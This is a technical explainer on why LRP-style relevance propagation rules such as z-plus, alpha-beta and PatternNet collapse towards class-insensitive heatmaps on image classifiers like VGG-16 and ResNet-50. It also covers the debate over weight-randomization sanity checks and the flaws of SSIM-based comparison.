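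The two-neuron example is a little too simple, though, because its signed product also approaches rank one when rescaled. After five layers the signed maps are (122, −121) and (−121, 122), which point in almost exactly opposite directions. This happens because, with two neurons, all vectors that sum to zero lie along one line. With three neurons and the columns (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), each layer multiplies every difference between classes by 4 and keeps its direction. After five layers the three class maps are (683, −341, −341), (−341, 683, −341) and (−341, −341, 683). No two of them lie along the same line, and the rescaled product approaches a matrix of rank two.

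Products of signed matrices can also collapse towards rank one. Repeated multiplication by one matrix usually turns every vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most, whatever the signs of its entries. Non-negative entries make the collapse unavoidable once the columns overlap enough, whereas with signed entries it depends on their values.

The walker argument depends on the sign of the shares, so it can also apply to rules that use negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri propose a variant of the alpha-beta rule that gives a positive share of relevance to inputs with negative contributions. The more active a neuron is, the more of its relevance goes to the inputs that excited it, and the rest goes to those that inhibited it. On VGG-16, all the shares are non-negative, so the argument applies, and the pixel rankings for the top two classes had a correlation of 1.00, as under z-plus.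 The argument also applies to the rule with α = β = 1/2 that Bach and colleagues gave as an example, because its shares are all non-negative too.

### A condition for the alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule with β > 0 can't be interpreted as a random walk, but the contraction coefficient still applies. Neumann and Schneider treat the coefficient as a norm, which is also defined for signed matrices. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector whose entries sum to zero, where the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

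Write the transition matrix as Z = αP − βN, where P holds the normalized positive contributions and N the normalized negative ones. Both matrices are non-negative with columns that sum to one, provided that every neuron has contributions of both signs. Let d be the difference between two relevance vectors with the same total, and let |d| be the sum of its absolute entries. Then:

1. Since d sums to zero, |Pd| ≤ τ(P) |d| and |Nd| ≤ τ(N) |d|.
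2. The triangle inequality gives |Zd| ≤ α |Pd| + β |Nd|.
3. Combining the two gives |Zd| ≤ (α τ(P) + β τ(N)) |d|.

The vector Zd also sums to zero, so the same step applies to the next layer. If α τ(P) + β τ(N) stays below some fixed number less than 1 in every layer, the differences between classes shrink exponentially and the maps collapse. For z-plus, where α = 1 and β = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition τ(P) < 1. If τ(P) = τ(N), the condition requires their common value to be below 1/(α + β), which is 1/3 for α = 2, β = 1 and 1/9 for α = 5, β = 4.

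The signed matrix in the table is an alpha-beta matrix with α = 2 and β = 1. Each upper neuron has one positive and one negative input, with the signs swapped between the two neurons. Their positive parts don't overlap, and neither do their negative parts, so both coefficients are 1 and the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. This matches the observed tripling, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

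This condition is sufficient but demanding. Suppose that the weights have random signs and equal sizes and that the inputs are equally active. Two upper neurons then share about half of their positive inputs, so the overlap and the coefficient are both about 0.5. The same holds for the negative part. For α = 2 and β = 1, the bound is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is too large to guarantee collapse. Weights of varying size reduce the overlap and raise the bound further. Yet Sixt and colleagues found that relevance propagation with these values of α and β does collapse on trained networks, so the bound's worst case must be far from typical.

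### How fast a finite network collapses

The theorem is about a product of infinitely many matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. After finitely many layers, the product is usually only close to rank one, so the top layer can still change the map slightly. Whether the change is visible depends on how quickly the product approaches rank one. The cosine proof doesn't establish this speed, because it only shows that the cosine keeps rising by factors greater than 1, and these factors must approach 1 since a cosine can't exceed 1.

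Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, starting from the top layer. They replaced each 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution, so that a layer with 256 and 128 channels became a 256 × 128 matrix. They compared several kinds of matrix and recorded the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product. One kind had only positive entries, which were the absolute values of normally distributed numbers. Another kind had the negative numbers replaced with zero, so about half of its entries were zero. For both kinds, the gap between the cosine and 1 shrank exponentially, only slightly more slowly when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction up to floating-point precision.

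The product approaches rank one faster than the contraction coefficient implies. For wide layers of clipped normal weights with equally active inputs, the overlap of a typical pair of columns is about 0.3. The coefficient is therefore at least 0.7, so the bound on the difference after seven layers is at least about 0.08. The bound is loose because it allows for all the relevance to sit on the two least similar neurons at every layer. In practice, the relevance spreads over hundreds of neurons and their differences average out.

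A rough estimate takes this averaging into account. Suppose that a layer has m inputs and that the shares vary independently around their mean of 1/m, with a standard deviation of s/m. When the matrix is applied to a difference d that sums to zero, the means cancel and only the random variation remains. The ordinary Euclidean length of d is then multiplied by about

s / √m

while the part common to both maps keeps its size if the layers are equally wide. For clipped normal weights s is about 1.46, so with 512 inputs the difference shrinks to about a fifteenth in each layer. After seven layers it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the original. The cosine between two nearly parallel vectors falls short of 1 by about half the square of their relative difference, which here is around 10⁻¹⁷, below what double-precision arithmetic can distinguish from zero. This agrees well with the simulation.

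The same estimate suggests why the alpha-beta rule can collapse even where the sufficient condition fails. Negative shares increase the variation s but leave the mean at 1/m:

| Rule | s | Factor per layer, 512 inputs | Factor per layer, 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.8 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 11.3 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Conservation guarantees a small positive mean. In a wide layer, this mean is common to hundreds of inputs and outweighs the random variation, so even a rule with many negative shares can lose information about the class. Conservation contributes to the collapse here, although it doesn't cause collapse by itself. Sixt and colleagues also simulated signed chains, weighting the positive entries by α and the negative ones by β, and found that these still collapsed when β was below about 4.

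Bouthat and colleagues give a more rigorous version of this idea for square matrices whose rows and columns both sum to one. They replace the contraction coefficient with the second-largest singular value, which for these matrices is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the Euclidean length of a vector whose entries sum to zero. If the gaps between 1 and each matrix's second-largest singular value add up to infinity, the product converges to the matrix with all entries equal. Transition matrices in a classifier normally don't have rows that sum to one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

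Trained networks also differ from the random chains in ways that should slow the collapse. If a few inputs are much more active than the rest, they receive most of the relevance, so the averaging is over fewer than m neurons. Trained weights also aren't independent of each other. In residual networks, such as ResNet-50, a skip connection carries each activation past one or more layers unchanged and adds it back in, so a walker that takes the skip stays in the same channel. If half of every neuron's relevance takes the skip, a block with a coefficient of 0.3 has an overall coefficient of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

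### Collapse within a location and across the image

The simulations also leave out spatial structure. The neurons of a convolutional layer form a grid of locations, with one neuron per channel at each location. A 1×1 convolution combines the channels at each location but doesn't connect different locations, so under z-plus a walker can change channel but not location. Two walkers at different locations never meet, and their columns are orthogonal, which is the case the theorem excludes.

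Sixt and colleagues conclude that with 1×1 kernels the collapse is only local. At each location p, the relevance approaches m_p u_p, where u_p is a fixed distribution over the channels and m_p is the total relevance at p, which no 1×1 layer can change. The upper layers lose control over which channels receive relevance at p, but they still determine how much relevance p receives. In the final map, they could brighten the region around the cat and darken the region around the dog, but they could not change which details appear within either region. The seven-step figure measures this local collapse, because the simulated kernels were 1×1.

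Max-pooling doesn't bring walkers together either. In VGG-16 the pooling windows don't overlap, so different pooling neurons always pass their relevance to different winning inputs, and the layer's coefficient is 1. The pooling switches that Gu and colleagues blamed for class insensitivity therefore leave the size of the difference between two classes unchanged.

A 3×3 convolution lets a walker move by at most one location per layer, so distant walkers need several layers to meet. In a strip of seven locations, walkers at opposite ends can first meet in the middle after three layers. *Gossip over Holonomic Graphs* gives a general result of this kind for n×n matrices with positive diagonals in which every state can eventually reach every other. In a product of at least n/2 (rounded down) such matrices, every two rows overlap, or every two columns in the notation used here. For n = 7, this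 threshold is also three.

But an overlap can be very small. If each neuron on the strip divides its relevance equally between its own location and its neighbours, a walker at the end reaches the middle in three steps with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18, so the contraction coefficient for the three layers together is 17/18, about 0.94. Over the same three layers, the channels at a single location could have collapsed almost completely. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect global collapse to be slower in convolutional layers than in dense layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron below.

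On VGG-16, the convolutional layers can't complete the global collapse by themselves. A neuron in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of the image 196 pixels wide. Two such neurons at opposite edges of a 224-pixel image have patches centred 208 pixels apart, so the patches share no pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri's measurements on cat and dog photographs also show that relevance stays near its location. Of the ten channels in this layer that carried the most evidence from the animal's head, typically only three were also among the top ten for its body. The global part of the collapse must therefore come largely from the three dense layers at the top, where a walker can reach any location in a single step.

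ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, but its last group of convolutions works on a grid of 7 × 7 locations. Sixt and colleagues argue that a few overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions on such a small grid are enough to cause considerable global collapse.

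## Which propagation rules and networks collapse

The theorem on non-negative matrices describes an infinite product and doesn't cover every propagation rule. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the collapse layer by layer in trained networks, for z-plus and related methods.

### Measuring collapse with two random vectors

Their measure, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), works as follows for one image and one rule:

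1. Run the image through the network. This fixes the activations and with them the transition matrices.
2. Choose a starting layer, normally the last one, and draw two random relevance vectors for it. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Send both vectors backward with the rule.
4. At every layer on the way down, compute the cosine similarity of the two relevance vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

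If the matrices passed so far multiply to a rank-one matrix, both results are multiples of the same vector, so their cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. Opposite signs are possible because the random vectors have negative entries. If the product has rank two or more, two random vectors almost never give parallel results, so one pair is enough to rule out an exact collapse. More pairs help to judge how close the product is to rank one when the collapse is incomplete.

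A more direct measure would be the ratio of the product's first two singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the ratio grows without limit as the product approaches rank one. Sixt and colleagues decided against this measure because it takes too much computation. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, about 3.2 million, so the product leading down to it from the 1,000 logits has 3.2 billion entries, and every image has its own product. CSC needs only two backward passes. It also works for methods whose backward pass isn't a matrix multiplication, such as guided backprop.

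Cosines close to 1 are easy to misread. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, the length of their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times that length:

| Cosine | Angle | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 45% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 1.4% |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 0.08° | 0.14% |

A difference could therefore still be visible in a heatmap at a cosine of 0.99, and some information about the start vector remains even at 1 − 10⁻⁶.

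In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute a separate cosine over the channels at each location and report the median. CSC therefore measures only local collapse in these layers, not whether the relevance ends up in the same parts of the image. The SSIM test described earlier covers this, because it compares whole maps. CSC is also hard to interpret at the pixels, where it jumps because each pixel has only three colour channels, so it is better to read the result at the first convolutional layer.

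### Results on three networks

The three networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. The small network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths through each network.

Besides z-plus, the z-rule and the alpha-beta rule, they tested several methods that change the backward pass in other ways. PatternNet and PatternAttribution use directions estimated from data. RectGrad, a relative of guided backprop, discarded the lowest 98% of gradient values in these tests. They also tested guided backprop itself, the deconvnet, and DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from the output for a reference image.

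| Method | CSC result |
|---|---|
| z-plus | Among the fastest to collapse |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Collapses |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Collapses considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest to collapse |
| PatternAttribution | Collapses more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided backprop, deconvnet, RectGrad | Collapse |
| z-rule | Does not collapse |
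| DeepLIFT | Does not collapse |
| DeepLIFT with its positive and negative parts separated | Among the fastest to collapse |

All methods except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99. Reaching that threshold would be weak evidence of class insensitivity on its own, but the same methods failed the SSIM test. On ResNet-50, that test split the methods into the same two groups.

Having few layers does little to prevent collapse. Under z-plus, the median cosine on the six-layer network was above 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the two relevance vectors typically differed by less than 0.14% at a given location. This is probably partly because the network is wide. Its first dense layer takes 8,192 inputs, and differences between relevance vectors average out quickly over so many neurons. ResNet-50 also collapsed, even though its skip connections should slow the process.

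### The alpha-beta rule with negative shares

The relevance vectors also aligned when α = 2 and β = 1, the most common setting after z-plus, so adding some negative relevance is not enough to keep a rule sensitive to the class.

Sixt and colleagues included α = 5 and β = 4 because their simulated chains of signed matrices had stopped collapsing at around β = 4. The collapse was indeed weaker on VGG-16. This is consistent with the averaging estimate from the previous section, by which VGG-16's wide layers should still shrink differences at these values and its narrow layers should enlarge them. ResNet-50 may have collapsed more because it has about three times as many layers and up to 2,048 channels per location.

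When α and β are large enough, the rule no longer collapses, but the maps become noisy. At α = 5 and β = 4, a neuron with inputs of both signs passes on 5 units of positive and 4 units of negative relevance for every unit it receives, and much of this must cancel in later layers.

Binder and colleagues found a related drawback on ResNet-50 and two newer networks, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T. They removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, most relevant first, and measured how fast the network's score fell. A faster fall counts as a better relevance map. The results got worse when β was too high, so the settings furthest from z-plus, which best avoid collapse, do badly on this test.

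### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) starts from a flaw in the z-rule that appears even in a linear model. Suppose a model has to recover a quantity y from two inputs. The first input is y + ε and the second is ε, where ε is a distractor that varies in strength. The weights (1, −1) recover y by subtracting the distractor. If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the z-rule gives them relevances of 2.5 and −2. These correctly sum to 0.5, but nearly all of the relevance comes from the distractor, which has no effect on the output. The ideal scores would be 0.5 and 0.

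Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in z-rule maps to such distractors. The forward pass cancels them, but multiplying each input by its weight brings them back. Their remedy is to learn from data the direction in which a neuron's inputs vary when its output varies. They call this direction the neuron's pattern. If w is the neuron's weight vector and C is the covariance matrix of its inputs, the pattern is

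a = C w / (wᵀ C w)

In the example, this gives (1, 0), the direction of the signal. PatternNet sends relevance backward through the patterns instead of the weights, while PatternAttribution sends it through the product of each weight and the matching pattern entry. Kindermans and colleagues showed that, on VGG-16, the learned patterns capture more information about a neuron's output than its weight vector does.

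The formula also explains why PatternNet collapses. Neurons in a dense layer share the same inputs, so C is roughly the same for all of them, and multiplying any vector by C turns it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. For example, if C stretches the first coordinate by 9 and leaves the second unchanged, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (9, 1) and (9, −1), and the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 13 degrees. Power iteration, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix, repeats this multiplication, and Sixt and colleagues note that computing a pattern amounts to one step of it.

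The patterns of a layer are therefore nearly parallel even before any layers are multiplied together. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the first singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second. If the leading directions of successive layers line up, the part of the relevance that still depends on the start vector shrinks by a similar factor in each layer. Patterns can have negative entries, so this collapse does not require non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues add that it may even be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the image, but it is a problem if someone reads the result as an explanation of one class.

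PatternAttribution is harder to analyse, because the singular values of an entry-by-entry product don't follow simply from those of its two factors. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must collapse. They offer two observations on VGG-16, after reducing the 3 × 3 kernels to 1 × 1:

- Within a layer, the first singular value stood out much more for PatternAttribution's matrices than for the plain weights.
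- Between neighbouring layers, they checked whether the directions that one layer stretches most are also those that the next layer stretches most. For the plain weights, combining layers this way reduced the ratio of the first two singular values. For PatternAttribution the ratio increased in some layers.

Both observations suggest collapse, and the CSC curves confirm it. But the analysis uses only one set of estimated patterns, so other training data or another network could give a different rate of collapse. The result also shows that treating each neuron soundly doesn't guarantee a sound map, because the information about the class is lost in the matrix product.

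### Guided backprop and the deconvnet fail differently

An ordinary gradient passes backward through a ReLU if the ReLU was active in the forward pass. The deconvnet lets a value through only if the value is positive, whether or not the ReLU was active. Guided backprop lets a value through only if the value is positive and the ReLU was active.

Discarding negative values makes the backward pass non-linear in the start vector. Suppose the pass for "cat" sends 2 to some neuron and the pass for "dog" sends −3. The neuron passes on 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If one pass starts from both classes together, the neuron receives −1 and passes on 0. No fixed transition matrix can produce all three results, so the theorem on matrix products doesn't apply.

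Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a different explanation, which is that guided backprop approximately reconstructs the input image. They first analyse a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one dense layer that produces the logits. For a given class, the argument is:

1. The backward pass starts with the weights that connect the hidden neurons to the class's logit. Guided backprop keeps only the positive ones, and their average is about the same for every class.
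2. At each patch of the image, it keeps only the filters that responded positively. A random filter can point in any direction, but the filters that respond positively to a patch point, on average, in the direction of that patch.
3. With many filters, the weighted sum at each patch is therefore close to a multiple of the patch itself.
4. Putting the patches back in their places gives roughly the original picture, whichever class the pass started from.

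The plain gradient keeps the negative weights in the first step. These cancel the positive ones on average, leaving no picture, only noise that depends on the class. Here, as under z-plus, discarding negative values leaves a positive average that all classes share and that outweighs their differences.

The two failures depend on architecture differently. Rank collapse builds up over several layers and is strongest in dense ones. Image reconstruction needs only one hidden layer, but it depends on small filters, because recovering a short vector by averaging takes far fewer samples than recovering a long one. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough to reconstruct a colour image closely. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognizable cat, while a dense network with 4,096 hidden neurons produced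 noise. On a smaller version of the picture, a dense network with 70,000 hidden neurons did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

The deconvnet doesn't use information about which filters responded, so its second step fails and it gave noise in the simple network. Adding a max-pooling layer changed this because the neuron with the largest activation in a pooling window has usually responded positively. The pooling switches therefore select much the same filters as the ReLU masks would have. This supports the earlier suspicion that the switches make the deconvnet insensitive.

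The theory is less complete for trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction is only partial. They compare the weights of two neurons in the first dense layer of VGG-16, find similar histograms, and conclude that all neurons in this layer would produce nearly the same map. But two neurons with the same histogram can have their large weights on different inputs, so the conclusion also depends on the assumption that such differences average out.

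The measurements are at least consistent with it. Nie and colleagues made maps for two random logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backprop or the deconvnet, on both random and trained VGG-16 networks. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backprop and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

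### Why the z-rule keeps information about the class

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that on networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, the z-rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input. Their proof follows relevance through two layers. If the bias counts as an input, the z-rule's denominator for an active neuron j is simply its activation a_j. The share that neuron i receives from j is then a_i w_ij / a_j, and the share that j receives from a neuron k above it is a_j w_jk / a_k. Multiplying the two gives

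a_i w_ij w_jk / a_k

The activation a_j cancels, and the same happens at every hidden layer. Starting from the logit also cancels the last denominator. This leaves a_i times a sum over all active paths from i to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. That sum is the gradient. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to the relevance or the gradient, and max-pooling passes both only to the winning input. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove the same result by induction over the layers in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

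The equivalence holds only if the denominators include the biases, and it is exact only without the small constant that some versions of the rule add for numerical stability. It also fails for activations such as the sigmoid, which aren't piecewise linear.

Because of this cancellation, the z-rule's large signed shares never accumulate, and its maps for two classes become parallel only if the gradients multiplied by the input do. Sixt and colleagues found no such alignment in their networks, though it could occur in others, because products of signed matrices can also approach rank one. The z-rule also inherits the gradient's noise. In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and found that its maps were crisp on clean images but deteriorated as they added noise to the pixels.

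### DeepLIFT mixes positive and negative relevance

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits. The input scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on the reference. The method splits each neuron's difference from its reference activation into a positive and a negative part, and can give each part its own multiplier, which is the change in output per unit of that part.

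Suppose an input is above its reference and feeds two neurons in the layer above with weights 2 and −1. It adds to the positive part of the first neuron's change and to the negative part of the second's. Its multiplier is therefore 2 times the first neuron's positive multiplier minus the second neuron's negative multiplier. If the input is below its reference, the positive and negative parts swap roles. The positive and negative multipliers of one layer thus each depend on both kinds of multiplier in the layer above.

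Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it prevents the collapse. In their altered version, positive relevance travels only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. In the negative chain, every matrix has only non-positive entries, but the product of two such matrices is non-negative, so the theorem applies to the layers taken in pairs. As predicted, the altered version collapsed, about as fast as z-plus. In the first layers of ResNet-50, its cosine dropped to 0, which they attribute to numerical instability.

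The ablation shows that DeepLIFT's protection from collapse doesn't come from separating positive and negative relevance. Under Rescale, the simpler of its two rules for ReLUs, a neuron's positive and negative multipliers are equal. The input in the example therefore receives 2 times the first neuron's multiplier minus the second's, as in an ordinary gradient calculation with signed weights. The calculation differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs, where DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the reference and the actual input.

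*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT and the z-rule give the same scores on ReLU networks without biases if the reference is zero. With biases, they can differ sharply. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −10 switches on when its input passes 10. At an input of 10.01, the z-rule assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero assigns 0.01 to the input and nothing to the bias, so its scores don't jump when the neuron switches on.

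### The gamma rule between the two extremes

Sixt and colleagues didn't test the gamma rule, which equals the z-rule at γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows. Its behaviour in between is easier to predict after rewriting it as an alpha-beta rule. For neuron j, let ρ_j be the total size of its negative contributions divided by the total of its positive ones. The gamma rule gives exactly the same shares as an alpha-beta rule with

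β_j = ρ_j / (1 + γ − ρ_j) and α_j = 1 + β_j

so each neuron has its own β. The neuron from the first section, with contributions 3, 2 and −1, has ρ = 0.2. At γ = 0 its β is 0.25, and at γ = 10 it is about 0.02.

An active ReLU neuron has more positive than negative input if the bias is included, so ρ_j is below 1 and β_j is below 1/γ. This gives an upper limit for every active neuron:

| γ | Limit on β_j |
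|---|---|
| 0 (z-rule) | None |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With γ = 1 in every layer, no active neuron has a β above 1. The alpha-beta rule with β = 1 collapsed in the CSC tests, so the gamma rule should also collapse when γ is 1 or more. A direct measurement would be better evidence, because β varies between neurons under the gamma rule.

When γ is very large, the gamma rule gives nearly the same map as z-plus for any class with a positive logit. The shares of an active neuron differ from its z-plus shares by less than 2/γ in total, so over n layers the two maps can differ by at most (1 + 2/γ)ⁿ − 1, measured as the sum of absolute differences. For 16 layers and γ = 1,000, this bound is about 0.03, on a scale where two maps with no overlap differ by 2. If the z-plus maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical, the gamma maps must be too.

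Such values occur in practice. Binder and colleagues show maps for SwinV2-Tiny, an image transformer, and describe γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. In their removal test, setting γ too low gave worse results on all three networks, as did setting β too high. SwinV2 doesn't use ReLUs, so a neuron's negative contributions can outweigh its positive ones and the limits in the table don't hold. Binder and colleagues instead assume that the negative total stays below √γ times the positive total. Under this looser condition, one layer turns a unit of positive relevance into at most 1/(√γ − 1) units of negative relevance, or about 0.03 at γ = 1,000, so the setting they recommend is still nearly a positive-only rule.

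## Heatmaps that survive randomized weights, and what that shows

A network whose upper layers have random weights can no longer classify anything. A map that explains its output should therefore differ from the trained network's map, but under z-plus and the other collapsing rules the two look almost the same. Researchers mostly agree on this result but disagree about what it means. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the maps do not explain the network's prediction. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that even a good map should change only a limited amount. Five of that paper's six authors, all but Weber, had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, Lapuschkin under the earlier surname Bach.

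### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced top-down randomization. For one image and one class, it works like this:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer as well, and continue downward until all the weights are random.
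4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

A variant of the test randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which was randomized in 17 blocks.

They ran the test because a convincing picture is weak evidence about a network. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map used to find a network's mistakes has to depend on what the network learned, and therefore on its weights.

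The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomization test, while guided backprop maps hardly changed at any stage. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in this experiment that had kept the guided backprop maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, guided backprop still failed for the upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues did not test z-plus.

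For the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the pixel values, whatever the gradient is, but the random weights scramble the signs. The same applies to the z-rule, which equals the gradient times the input on ReLU networks. Sundararajan and Taly, whom Binder, Weber and colleagues cite, made this point about integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over images between a blank one and the real one. The method passes the test only when the scores keep their signs.

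### What changes besides the start vector

Explaining a different class changes only the start vector q. Randomizing the upper layers also changes their transition matrices, their activations and the logit. But the forward pass runs from the pixels upward, so the lower layers keep their activations as well as their weights, and their transition matrices stay the same. Under z-plus, the contraction coefficients of these matrices limit how much the heatmap can change, just as they do when the class changes.

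When only the last layer is randomized, the two tests are almost the same, because the explained logit behaves like the logit of a new, meaningless class. Suppose the top hidden layer has one neuron for cat features and one for dog features, both equally active. The trained cat logit has weights 2 and −1, so z-plus gives all the relevance to the cat neuron. After randomization the weights are 0.5 and 0.7, and the relevance shares become 0.42 and 0.58. A map drawn at this layer would show this large change. If the relevance then passes through five more layers, each with the contraction coefficient of 0.3 from the earlier two-neuron example, the difference shrinks from 0.58 to about 0.0014 at the pixels.

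The collapse also implies that the map should start to change once the randomization reaches layers close to the pixels. With only two of the five layers intact, up to 9% of the relevance could move, compared with 0.24% when all five are intact.

A class swap is informative only if the two classes need different evidence. Randomization doesn't have this limitation. A random logit has no connection with what the network learned about a class such as cats, so the test works even on a photograph with a single object.

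### Results on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on the same 200 ImageNet images as their other experiments, randomizing VGG-16 from the last layer to the first and comparing maps by SSIM. The collapsing methods, including z-plus, still produced maps with an SSIM close to 1 after the randomization had passed the three dense layers and reached the convolutional ones. The z-rule, DeepLIFT and the gradient-based methods produced clearly different maps. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50 and in the random-logit test.

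*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) reports a compatible result from image experiments, in which DeepLIFT and all methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to randomization.

In the comparison by Sixt and colleagues, randomizing the last layer sometimes made the explained logit negative, which reversed the sign of the whole z-plus map. This happens about half the time when the random weights are centred on zero. Once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a reversed map looks like a photographic negative of the original, and its SSIM with the original is low even though the relative importance of the pixels is the same.

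Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original with an inverted copy of the new map and reported the higher of the two scores. This seems reasonable for a test of where the relevance goes. The reversal does indicate that the new logit is negative, but that can be read from the logit itself. Starting every pass from 1 instead of the logit would have avoided the reversal.

These reversals differ from the sign changes that Adebayo and colleagues saw with gradient times input. There, only some pixels changed sign, so different parts of the picture counted as evidence for and against the class, and inverting the whole map would not restore the original division.

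### From unchanged maps to unfaithful maps

Sixt and colleagues put their conclusion in one sentence: a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the network's prediction faithfully. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The upper layers decide the prediction. In particular, the last layer's weights are all that distinguishes the cat logit from the dog logit.
2. If the upper layers change so that the prediction changes, a faithful map of the prediction must change too.
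3. Under z-plus and similar rules, the map hardly changes.
4. These maps are therefore not faithful to the prediction.

The first premise is hard to deny for the last layer but less certain for a layer in the middle of a residual network, where part of the signal bypasses the randomized weights.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, because it doesn't specify how much a map must change. If any change is enough, even one in the sixth decimal place, then z-plus passes. If the map must change as much as the gradient does, we need a reason to think that the gradient changes by the right amount. The third premise depends on the similarity score and on how the researchers prepared the maps.

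The conclusion is also narrow. A map that fails to explain the cat logit could still accurately show which parts of the image activate the network. Adebayo and colleagues called methods that fail the test inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as debugging, but said they did not intend the paper as a verdict on existing methods.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues first criticize the similarity scores. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, using the formula

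SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C_1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C_1) × (2σ_AB + C_2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2)

where μ is the mean score in the patch, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance between the two maps. C_1 and C_2 are small constants. If the maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero, and the second factor is only C_2 / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2). With the usual constant for maps scaled from 0 to 1, C_2 = 0.0009, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both maps, this is about 0.01. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove that no pair of maps with the same means and variances and a non-negative covariance can do better. A method that ignores both the image and the network and returns random numbers would therefore pass with an excellent score.

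They show that other measures have the same weakness. Two uncorrelated noise maps have an expected rank correlation of zero. If each map is divided by its root mean square, the average squared difference between two independent noise maps centred on zero is 2, the highest value possible without a negative correlation. In their measurements, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent sensitivity is noise, since gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise.

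A low similarity score between heatmaps made before and after randomizing a model's weights doesn't prove that the heatmaps are good, because random numbers would also score low. People still treat it as proof. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original test to a transformer called HiT, finds that its maps change a lot after randomization, and takes this to indicate that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

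The argument is much less useful as a defence of z-plus. Noise can lower a method's similarity score, which makes the gradient look better than it is, but it can't raise the z-plus score to nearly 1. Correcting for noise would lower the gradient's rank, but the z-plus map would still barely change when the weights are randomized.

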